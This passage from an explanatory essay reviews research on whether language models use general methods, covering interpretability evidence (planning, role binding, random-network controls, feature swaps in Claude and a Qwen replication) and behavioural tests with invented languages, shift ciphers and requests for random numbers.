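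Among five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. The two smallest always chose "a". Features for the planned word, such as "accountant", were already active before the article. Setting these features to zero made successful models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made failing models much better. The features had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", the more common article. So the models seem to use the planned word mainly to override their default choice of "a".

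In couplets, steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line led the larger Qwen-3 models to use the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The largest model normally rhymed about 60 percent of the time. But steering did not make the words before the rhyme suit it any better. A steered model was as likely to produce the new rhyme when completing the original second line as when completing the one it had written under steering. Most of the rhyming circuits that Hanna and Ameisen traced became active late, when features for the approaching end of a line led the model to attend to the first line and retrieve its sound.

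This is hard to reconcile with the claim that planning is universal, since Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models. Differences between the tests may explain the conflict. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which may produce the rhyme regardless of the words before it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so only the words leading up to the rhyme could help the model produce it.

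Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where models keep the rhyme while they write. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, and the probes did well in the largest models of three families. Then they replaced those activations with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match, in 63 percent of attempts at the best layer (95 percent confidence interval 48 to 78). The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so these models didn't use the information about the rhyme that was present at the line break.

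A replacement at the last word of the first line did change their rhyme. But a model that depends on that word throughout may simply draw on it when producing the rhyme. Steering at that word would then change the information the model draws on, and the new rhyme wouldn't show that the model had chosen anything in advance. The effect on words before the rhyme, such as the choice between "a" and "an", is therefore better evidence for planning in open models.

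Planning also seems to be limited to tasks that demand it. Ma and Rui trained similar probes on ordinary text, and these predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. Hanna and Ameisen describe the abilities they found as piecemeal, with separate circuits for articles and for couplets. Such models have methods for handling only some constraints, and larger models have more of these methods.

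### Words and their roles

The studies of addition and rhyme each cover one behaviour. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly how models store the arrangement of words and symbols.

Suppose a model represented a sentence by adding up a list of numbers for each word. Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same, because the order of addition makes no difference. McCoy and colleagues tested whether models instead bind each word to its role in the sentence, according to this formula:

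activations = *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

Here *f*₁ is a list of numbers for the first word, and *r*₁ is a list for its role, such as subject or object. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result so it can match the model's activations.

For example, let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" (3, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Cats as subject gives (1, 0, 2, 0) and dogs as object gives (0, 3, 0, 1), so "cats chase dogs" is their sum, (1, 3, 2, 1). "Dogs chase cats" gives (3, 1, 1, 2). Without roles, both sentences would give (4, 3).

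The researchers chose the possible roles by hand and adjusted the numbers in the formula until its output was as close as possible to a model's activations. They then replaced the activations with the formula's output and checked whether the model's answers stayed the same. They first tested small networks that copied or rearranged lists of letters, and then seven language models, where they used the activations at the full stop after a sentence or list. For simple sentences, a separate network could reconstruct every word from the formula's output. But the researchers had added that network, so its success didn't show that the language models use this structure themselves.

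The main test avoided this problem. It used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, logical deductions, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence, such as making it passive. The researchers replaced the activations in every layer, for all the parts of the input that varied, with values from the formula, and let GPT-OSS write the answer. Its accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task, and the gap was largest in arithmetic. The formula worked best when the activations at each word also included the earlier words and their roles. It did worse when all words had the same role, which ignores their arrangement.

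McCoy and colleagues then edited single parts of the formula. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it back as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS continued as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In −2 + 3 × −4, they changed the 3 to an 8, and the model's answer changed from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3 percent of the time on average. Some edits had further effects. When the researchers moved a clause from a singular noun to a plural one, the model also made the clause's verb plural.

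The formula could have succeeded without systematic binding if it had stored "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as two unrelated entries. To rule this out, the researchers fitted it again without certain combinations, such as "scientist" as a subject, and then tested it on sentences that contained them. If three combinations were new, random guessing would put the three words in the right places one time in six. When an input contained several new combinations, the formula did much better than guessing on five of the six tasks, the exception being arithmetic. For arithmetic, the model may store each combination of number and position separately, but noise in the fit could also explain the result.

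This is broader evidence against the claim that language models stitch text together haphazardly than any single attribution graph, because it covers whole tasks instead of prompts that happened to give a readable result. It still depends on choices by the researchers, who generated the inputs from templates and picked domains where the roles are easy to define. They ran the full test on only one model because it took more than 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. The formula also describes how the model stores information but doesn't explain how the model computes with it.

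The study is less relevant to the no-meaning reading, because turning a sentence into the passive requires knowing which noun is the subject but not what an economist is.

In one of McCoy and colleagues' tests on longer sentences, the network that reconstructs sentences was right 71 percent of the time when it received GPT-OSS's real activations, and 96 percent when it received the formula's version of them. They infer that the model follows the formula only approximately, and that the formula works better because it leaves out the noise. They don't claim that language models are symbolic programs, and they add that the deviations might be useful, for instance for the parts of language that don't follow strict rules.

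## How reliable the evidence from inside the models is

Almost every finding from inside a large model depends on something researchers added, such as a probe, a stand-in network or a list of candidate procedures. Any of these could make the model look more orderly than it is. To see how easily this happens, several groups have applied the usual methods to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, or to networks small enough for a computer to list and check a huge number of explanations.

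### Readable features in random networks

A sparse autoencoder is similar to the stand-in behind an attribution graph, but its features reconstruct the activations of a single layer. There are too many features to label by hand, so a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label. It then uses the label to distinguish passages in which the marked words activate the feature from passages in which they don't. The better it does this, the higher the feature's score.

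Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high interpretability scores require a trained model. (An earlier version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They made copies of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and gave the copies random weights. They then trained new autoencoders on each copy and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The trained network's features scored higher in the smallest models, but the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest.

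The text itself may explain much of this. A transformer starts by turning each token into a fixed list of numbers. Random weights scramble the list for "France" in a similar way each time, so the autoencoder can learn a feature for the result. The label "the word France" would then be accurate and score highly, although the untrained network contains no information about France. In a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random list every time a token appeared, and the scores fell to roughly the level of guessing.

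Another measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract, whereas most features in the random networks stayed specific to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that high average scores can't show that autoencoders find something real in trained models.

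This weakens any argument that a model must have learned concepts because thousands of its features have sensible labels. It weakens the evidence from the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku much less, because replacing those features changed the model's answer as predicted, and a random network doesn't produce such answers in the first place.

### Many explanations for one small network

Many explanations can fit the same trained network, even when its output is correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They wanted to know which logical steps it uses. It could compute "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

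We can't always determine what a neuron computes by looking at its activations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. We can say it computes "A or B" if we count values above 0.5 as "yes", or "A and B" if we count only values above 1.5, and both readings fit every activation.

Méloux and colleagues first listed all the parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85 such circuits, which could each be interpreted as a series of logical steps in an average of 536 consistent ways. They then started from two candidate procedures and searched for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps, using interventions to check each match. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

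Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but the decline levelled off after four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

A circuit that reproduces a model's answers is weak evidence about how the model gets them. For instance, the arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B does nearly as well as the whole model, but that doesn't show whether its neurons follow the rules researchers assigned to them. The evidence for those rules comes from switching off the neurons for one rule and checking which sums go wrong.

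In the small network, this ambiguity extends to whether the network uses a procedure or a table. "A without B, or B without A" is a logical rule, but it is also a complete list of the inputs for which the answer is 1. A procedure differs from a table only when a task has too many inputs to list.

Méloux and colleagues point out that we may not need a unique explanation if the ones we have predict what a network does and help us control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities but predict the same results. To refute the no-method reading, it would often be enough to know that every explanation that fits involves a general procedure, but nobody can list all the explanations that fit a large language model.

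### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Researchers often propose an algorithm and look for a mapping between its steps and a network's activations. They then change the activations mapped to one step and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, one can match almost any network to any algorithm. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that each possible output has some activations that produce it.

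One task uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". An algorithm might find the repeated name and output the other one. A random network might have an activation of 4.71 for this sentence and 0.38 for the version in which Mary gives the drink. A codebook could translate 4.71 as "John is repeated" and 0.38 as "Mary is repeated". To change "John is repeated" to "Mary is repeated", the codebook would only have to supply an activation that happens to make the network output "John". The test would then succeed even though the algorithm is in the codebook rather than the network.

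Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice. With a flexible enough mapping, they matched randomly initialized language models to an algorithm for this task with 100 percent accuracy. They also matched the smallest trained Pythia models to it, though those models can't do the task at all. In another task, earlier researchers had found that the algorithm fitted a network's first layer best, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful mappings.

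The usual defence is to allow only linear mappings, which can stretch and rotate the activations but can't encode an arbitrary lookup table. So it mattered that linear probes could also read and edit the board in the Othello network, after the first study had needed nonlinear ones. But networks may store some information in ways that no linear mapping can read. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no principled point at which a mapping becomes too flexible. They also found that the longer a model had trained, the simpler the mapping could be, so the complexity required is some evidence about the model.

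Testing a mapping on new sentences helps, because a mapping that had only memorized its examples would fail on sentences it hadn't seen. The test is a weaker safeguard if the mapping is powerful enough to learn the task itself, because it would then work on new sentences too. In the study of Karel programs, the control with invented command meanings guards against this.

### Answers that the researchers did not insert

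An intervention is more convincing if it makes the network produce a specific answer that the researchers did not insert. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports many tests of this kind on Claude models. The paper compares the representations the researchers found with consciously accessible information in humans, but the experiments on reasoning don't depend on that comparison.

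Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a set of activations disposes the model to say, now or later:

word scores = *W* · norm(*J* · *h*)

Here *h* is the list of activations at one token in one layer. *J* describes how a tiny change to those activations affects the last layer at the same token and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The function norm rescales the result, and *W* is the table the model uses to turn its last activations into token scores. Averaging picks out what the activations tend to make the model output in general, rather than their effect in one prompt.

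The lens also gives each word a direction in the activations, and researchers can edit the activations along that direction. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers then swapped "spider" with "ant". If the activations measure 5 along the "spider" direction and 1 along "ant", the swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves the rest alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, although the swap introduced only the ant and not its number of legs. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5.

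Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping "8" for "6" directly, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the answer. If the "ant" direction had worked only because it contained a little of "6", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether any edit to the concept would have had the same effect. They represented each intermediate concept by averaging activations from other prompts, without using the lens, and split the result into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in 6 percent when the researchers stopped it from acting through the lens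 directions.

The same swap should work for different questions. Replacing France with China led the model to give China's capital, language and continent when asked for each. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The swaps often failed, but case-by-case stitching gives no reason to expect one edit to work for several questions.

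Some of the predictions were that a swap would have no effect. The researchers swapped Spanish for French inside the model while it worked on a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. If the swap had simply pushed the model towards French, or damaged it, the continuation should have changed too.

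### Replication on an open model

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had worked on the modular addition and Othello networks, was one of them. He found the evidence for a kind of working memory compelling. He and two junior researchers also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model.

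Nanda's commentary discusses another possible explanation for the two-step results. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might connect champagne with a general "Frenchness" and the question with capitals, then add the two to get Paris, without identifying France as a separate step. Editing the model's representation of France would still change the answer, because France and Paris share the Frenchness. But swapping in a different answer should then work about as well as swapping in a different country. In the relevant layers of Claude, swapping the intermediate concept worked better, so Nanda considers this explanation unlikely in that model.

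In Qwen, however, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. The poetry and arithmetic experiments did not replicate at all, and he thinks this may be because his team made mistakes or the model was weaker. The tests with several languages did replicate, both when his team read the activations and when they edited them. Swaps had a weak effect on Qwen's reports about what it was thinking of.

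Nanda concludes that his team replicated the core claims, which seems fair for the existence of verbalizable representations. But the replication failed or was ambiguous in experiments where a model works through several steps or prepares for a later word, and positive results there would count most against the no-method reading. For now, the evidence that models use intermediate results in this way comes mainly from Claude. The earlier Dallas experiment supports it with a different method, but Anthropic ran that experiment too.

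His team also made the new finding that, on ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean". When the researchers steered the activations away from these tokens, Qwen missed puns more often, although simply removing the tokens' directions had little effect. Qwen normally recognized "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a joke, but when steered it could respond with the health benefits of eggs. Nanda calls this preliminary and warns that such steering might just break the model, which is hard to rule out. Far more kinds of damage could make a model miss a joke than could make it answer 6 instead of 8.

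### Whether claims about internals need behaviour

The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that looking inside a language model is the wrong place to start when attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to it. They object to a common method in which researchers find an internal representation, check it against a list of things a belief should do, and conclude that the model has beliefs if the representation passes. The list might require the representation to be accurate, to fit with other representations, to appear across many topics and to guide the output.

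Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for a purpose. A defence lawyer may act in court as if her client were innocent without believing it. Her acceptance is accurate if he is innocent, fits with the rest of her case and guides what she says, so it could pass the same tests as a belief. To tell the two apart, we would have to change the evidence or the stakes and see whether she still treats him as innocent. They doubt that probes can make such distinctions and want researchers to study behaviour across varied conversations first.

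They borrow a parallel from a 2017 neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with electric fields, and researchers had studied their brains by applying signals to the whole fish. When the researchers later watched the fish hunt, they realized that prey produces much narrower signals. Using those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

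Friedman and Duede are right that a probe can mislead if nobody tests what the network does. For example, a probe could read most of the board from the Othello network trained on expert games, although the network did not reliably keep track of the game. A probe's result also depends on which concepts it looks for, as the early failure of linear probes for black and white discs showed.

But behaviour can leave questions open that only internal evidence can answer. The small networks gave equally good answers whether they added with the Clock or another procedure, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its own addition did not match its attribution graph. Friedman and Duede accept that self-reports can mislead and that research on internals is worthwhile. They say only that such research can't provide the whole explanation, or even most of it.

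Their argument is also about mental states, and a model can have a general method for adding numbers without believing anything. Their demand for "severe" tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail, is the most useful part for judging claims about methods. Label scores are not severe tests, because random networks can pass them. Nor is a match found with an unrestricted mapping. The swaps in Claude come closer. They already test behaviour, since they succeed only if the output changes in the predicted way, but most used short, artificial prompts.

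### Ranking the evidence

The kinds of internal evidence below run from weakest to strongest, according to how well each excludes a spurious account.

| Kind of evidence | What could still explain it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Features with readable labels | Regularities in the text that random weights preserve | The random Pythia models of Heap and colleagues |
| A match found with a very flexible mapping | The mapping does the work | The random language models of Sutter and colleagues |
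| A linear probe that does better than on an untrained network | The information is present but the network doesn't use it | Rhymes at the line break in Qwen3-32B |
| Removing a part, or steering against it, makes the network worse | General damage | The puns that Qwen 3.6 27B missed under steering |
| A circuit that gives the right answers alone | Other circuits and procedures fit equally well | The 85 circuits of Méloux and colleagues |
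| An edit that produces a specific answer nobody inserted | The edit contains part of the answer | Spider and ant in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Such edits with a simple mapping, on new inputs, repeated by other groups | The task may be unusually orderly | The board in Othello networks |

This order is approximate, and a result with good controls can rank higher. For example, a careful removal experiment that impairs only the sums it was predicted to impair is better evidence than an edit that works on a single prompt.

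The clearest results in the last row so far come from small networks. Among results from large models, the edits to words and roles in GPT-OSS-20b are nearly as clear, because they used a linear step and the underlying formula worked on new combinations. However, McCoy and colleagues ran the full test on only one model. The two-step results in Claude have good controls but no clear replication. A team with an open model could provide one by using harder questions, on which swapping the intermediate concept works at an earlier layer than swapping the answer.

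## Experiments that set a rule against the likely answer

Suppose a language model completes "Two plus two equals" with "four". It may have added the numbers or produced "four" because that word usually follows the phrase. The correct answer is also the likely one, so we learn almost nothing about how the model reached it.

To test whether a model applies rules or relies only on familiar wording, researchers give it a rule whose correct result is text that hardly ever occurs. A model that applies the rule should still get the answer right, while one that relies only on familiar wording should drift back to ordinary text. These experiments need only the model's output, so anyone can run them on commercial models whose weights are secret, but they give only indirect evidence about what happens inside the model.

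### Rules from invented languages

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, a preprint from a group at the University of Vermont, tests this with made-up languages. The researchers described each language in plain English and gave no examples of correct output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2-32B, Llama-3-70B and two versions of Qwen3-32B, one with a "thinking" mode that writes out intermediate steps and one without. Only Llama had no post-training. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule.

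The easiest rules concern a language whose words consist of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as VF, PX and ZD. One prompt listed the pairs and requested a story in the new language, another listed the same pairs but requested a story in English, and a third requested a story without mentioning the pairs. If the models only echoed letters from the prompt, the first two prompts should have led to similar text. In GPT-4o's stories, the listed pairs made up a median of 57 percent of all letter pairs after the first prompt, 0.2 percent after the second and none after the third. OLMo and Qwen with thinking showed the same pattern. Llama did not use the pairs reliably more often after the first prompt than after the second.

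This test was undemanding. The language has no vocabulary, so the researchers could count letter pairs but not check whether the text told a story.

In the second group of rules, every clause gets an extra, irrelevant verb ending in -qw. The first version of the prompt describes this verb only as irrelevant. The second adds that it should feel random and be unrelated to the first verb, so a valid story might begin "The sun rose studyqw over the horizon". The researchers scored the similarity of the two verbs, with scores close to 1 for words used in similar ways. With the first version, the median was about 0.9 for GPT-4o, OLMo and Qwen without thinking. With the second, similarity fell in all five models, although they also marked fewer verbs correctly. Neighbouring verbs in English usually have related meanings, so the models moved away from likely text and towards what the instruction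 required.

The hardest rules are for translation. One task is translating "Mary spoke to her mother. Her mother smiled" from an invented language A into an invented language B. In A, the verb comes last and the ending -qw marks the past. In B, the verb comes before the object, -jx marks the past and -qw marks the future, so a model that copied the endings would get the tense wrong. B also describes relatives by time. The prompt's only example is John's grandfather, who is "vfmqimqiJohn", or he-before-before-John. The correct answer is "Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary. PxmqiMary qtojx." "PxmqiMary" means she-before-Mary, or Mary's mother. To get this right, a model has to infer from the grandfather example that each "before" means one generation.

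The other translation task uses digits and punctuation. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes 354075608095!, with zeros separating the words. "Her" is 354, where 3 stands for a pronoun, 5 for female and 4 for possession. "Mother's" is 756, where 7 is a parent, 5 again means female and 6 marks possession on a noun. "Cat" is 8. "Was happy" is 95!, where 9 is the verb "to be", 5 now marks the past and the exclamation mark adds a positive feeling.

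All five models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did when the language used letters, but most of them failed when it used digits. One score, with a maximum of 1, measures how many short runs of characters an output shares with the correct answer. The median score was 0.65 for Qwen with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o and zero for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with thinking occasionally produced exactly the right translation.

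Even a few exact answers are hard to dismiss. Someone picking characters at random from the ten digits, the exclamation mark and the hash sign would get all 13 characters right for the first sentence about once in 100 trillion attempts. Counts from large text collections didn't produce the answers either. The Vermont researchers call their result an existence proof, meaning that some models can sometimes follow such rules. They don't claim that models do so reliably or understand as people do, or that the study identifies the mechanism.

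Within those limits, the translations are good evidence against the no-method reading, because they combine roughly 15 rules in one task and 17 in the other. The grandfather example also counts a little against the no-meaning reading, because the right answer depends on how generations relate to one another, which the model has to supply itself.

The study has weaknesses. It is the first of two planned parts and covers seven of 17 sets of prompts. A copying mistake left two of the three wordings of one prompt identical. The text names GPT-4o, but the table of models lists GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The newest model, Qwen3-32B, dates from April 2025. One success by an old model is enough to show that success is possible, but we can learn little from these results about how often current models succeed.

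A more serious objection is that the models may have seen the rules or similar exercises before. During pilot tests, ChatGPT seemed to recall parts of a rule weeks after the researchers had first tried it. The researchers think it very unlikely that the rules reached the tested models' training data, but they can't rule it out. Models have also seen plenty of codes and grammar exercises on the web. I don't think this second kind of exposure supports the no-method reading, because if a model learned from old exercises how to solve new ones with different symbols and rules, it learned a method.

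### Ciphers and the pull of likely answers

Invented languages show whether a model can follow an unfamiliar rule. Ciphers are better for measuring how much less reliably a model follows a rule when the correct answer is unlikely text, because researchers can keep the rule the same and change only the answer.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 12, W becomes I, E becomes Q and L becomes X, so "Well" becomes "Iqxx". Counting 12 places back from each letter decodes it. The procedure is the same for normal sentences and nonsense, so a system that follows it should decode both equally well.

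McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. They had predicted this effect from the way such models are trained, which is by autoregression, or predicting each word from the words before it. When they asked GPT-4 to reverse a list of words, it was right 97 percent of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53 percent if it wasn't. In both tasks, the rule for finding the answer is the same however likely the answer is.

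Accuracy also depends on how common the task is. People on internet forums hide spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and this shift appears over 100 times as often in web text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words have the right lengths and the fourth is correct, but the rest is fluent text unrelated to the original, which makes this one of the published examples closest to haphazard stitching.

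Similarly, GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it answered 457.6 rather than the correct 490.2.

GPT-4 decoded 13 percent of the unlikely messages correctly, while a model that only produced likely text would have decoded almost none of them. But GPT-4 was less accurate on unlikely messages than on likely ones, and a reliable procedure would have been equally accurate on both.

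### Three causes of error

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tried to separate the influences on such answers. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B seven-letter strings encoded with each of the 25 shifts and had them decode one letter at a time, writing down each step (a "chain of thought"). Some strings decoded to common words, such as "mariner", and others to nonsense, such as "xcbrouw".

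Each way of solving the task would produce a different pattern of errors. A perfect procedure would always be right. An error-prone procedure would make more errors when there were more places to count. Counting can go in either direction, so a shift of *k* takes the smaller of *k* and 26 − *k* places, and a shift of 25 is as easy as a shift of 1. Memory of familiar ciphers would produce a peak in accuracy at a shift of 13, the most common shift but also the hardest to count. A preference for likely text would make real words easier than nonsense.

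GPT-4 showed signs of all three imperfect strategies. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered towards 25, and it did better on real words throughout. In a statistical model, the number of places shifted, the popularity of the shift and the probability of the answer each had an effect on accuracy. The other two models showed similar trends.

The written steps show where the preference for likely answers affected the answer. If GPT-4 decodes four letters as S, T, A and Z, the answer should be "STAZ", but it may write "STAY" because that is a word. Prabhakar and colleagues counted how often the steps and the final answer were right. Adding up their counts gives the following totals for GPT-4, out of 100 strings in each row.

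| Shift and type of answer | All steps right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 4, common words | 26 | 53 |
| 4, nonsense | 21 | 8 |
| 13, common words | 16 | 70 |
| 13, nonsense | 16 | 26 |

GPT-4's steps were right about as often for nonsense as for common words. So the counting hardly depended on the answer's probability, and most of the difference in accuracy arose when GPT-4 put the letters together. For common words, it often corrected mistakes it had made in the steps. With a shift of 4, it turned many correct strings of letters into wrong answers when the correct answer was nonsense. With a shift of 13, its final answers were right more often than its steps even for nonsense, perhaps because it had memorized that cipher and could decode the string without the steps.

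This pull towards familiar words can be methodical. Suppose someone decodes a word by steps that are prone to error, and the result favours "STAZ" over "STAY" by 20 to 1, but "STAY" appears in messages 1,000 times as often as "STAZ". Multiplying the odds, as in the coin game, favours "STAY" by 50 to 1. A sensible person decoding a garbled message would also choose "STAY", which is a mistake here only because the task was to apply the rule exactly.

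Two further tests by Prabhakar and colleagues bear on whether GPT-4 was following a method. When they told it to work out each letter but write an asterisk instead, it did about as badly as with no steps at all, so it had been relying on the letters it wrote. When they put many errors into the worked example in the prompt, its accuracy stayed about the same. It seems to have learned the procedure in training and used the example mainly for the format. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect at an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, which shows that it could do the arithmetic. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the model combines memorization with a noisy form of genuine reasoning. They tested only one task, but it was one where memorization and reasoning are unusually easy to separate.

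### Reasoning models and answer probability

OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason in steps before answering, which might have removed the preference for likely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the 2023 tests on an early version, o1-preview, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). In many cases o1-preview did much better than older models, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely.

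The frequency of the task seemed to matter less. On five kinds of task, o1 was about as accurate on rare versions as on common ones, but it made so few mistakes on some that a difference would have been hard to see. So the researchers made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, except when the answer was very likely.

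The length of o1's hidden reasoning was a more sensitive measure of difficulty than its accuracy. Forming acronyms from the first letters of words is common, while forming them from the second letters is rare. o1 got 100 percent of the first-letter acronyms right and 99.9 percent of the second-letter ones, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter ones. A rare rule can therefore be harder for a model to follow even when nearly all its answers are correct.

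Newer reasoning models are much stronger than o1-preview and would probably make few mistakes on short ciphers. If so, accuracy on these tasks would no longer be a good measure of whether models still have a preference for likely text, and researchers would need harder examples or token counts to find out. In the 2025 experiments with invented languages, Qwen3-32B did worse with digits than with letters even in thinking mode, but the two languages also have different rules, so this doesn't isolate the effect of unlikely text. To avoid errors on unlikely text, McCoy and colleagues suggest giving the model a tool that runs code, since a short program would decode "xcbrouw" as easily as "mariner".

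### Asking for a random number

Recent models still produce the likely answer on a much simpler request. If someone asks for a random whole number from 1 to 10, each number should have a probability of 0.1. A language model could do this perfectly just by giving the ten numbers equal scores, because the sampling program supplies the randomness.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports what happened when researchers made several such requests 200 times each.

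| Request | Most common answer | Share of answers | Share if all were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 4% |
| Coin toss | heads | 85% | 50% |

When the model was told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52 percent of cases. The most frequent picks between 1 and 100 for models from five other families were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

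Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that models chose the same few numbers most often across a range of temperatures. The formula for turning scores into probabilities helps explain why. Suppose a model gives 7 a probability of 0.97 at temperature 1 and divides the rest equally among the other nine numbers. Then 7 is 291 times as likely as any of the others. At temperature 2, this ratio shrinks to its square root, about 17, but 7 still has a probability of about 0.65.

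Much of the preference comes from post-training. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches them to follow instructions. In all 15 usable pairs, the choices were less even after tuning. For the range from 1 to 10, the tuned models chose 7 most often in 28 of 33 tests. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) points out that people also choose 7 too often when asked for a random number. It found that models without post-training were also far from perfectly random, but when writing sequences of ten numbers, models with post-training deviated roughly ten times as much or more.

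These results make the randomness reading hard to defend, because the models' answers are predictable even when the user explicitly asks for random ones. But the results don't show that the models follow rules well. The models gave a familiar number instead of choosing evenly as instructed, much as models gave a familiar word instead of applying the rule for decoding "STAZ". The 2026 paper's title makes a similar point, since a model that can describe a distribution seems to have learned the rule but doesn't apply it when it answers.

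### Changed problems and longer puzzles

Another way to look for a method is to change a problem without changing the method needed to solve it. Someone who can solve a word problem about five apples should be able to solve the same problem about seven pears. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) made controlled changes to problems like those in GSM8K, a popular test of multi-step mathematical reasoning. The Vermont researchers cite it as showing that strong performance can get worse when the problems change. They also note that GPT-4 had scored 92 percent on GSM8K.

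A lower score on changed problems suggests that a model was relying partly on familiar details, as the small models that compared countries did. It doesn't show that the model had no method, because a model with an error-prone method could also lose accuracy if the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. We would need to know which changes lowered the score most. A drop after changing only the names would be stronger evidence that the model relied on familiar details than a drop after adding digits.

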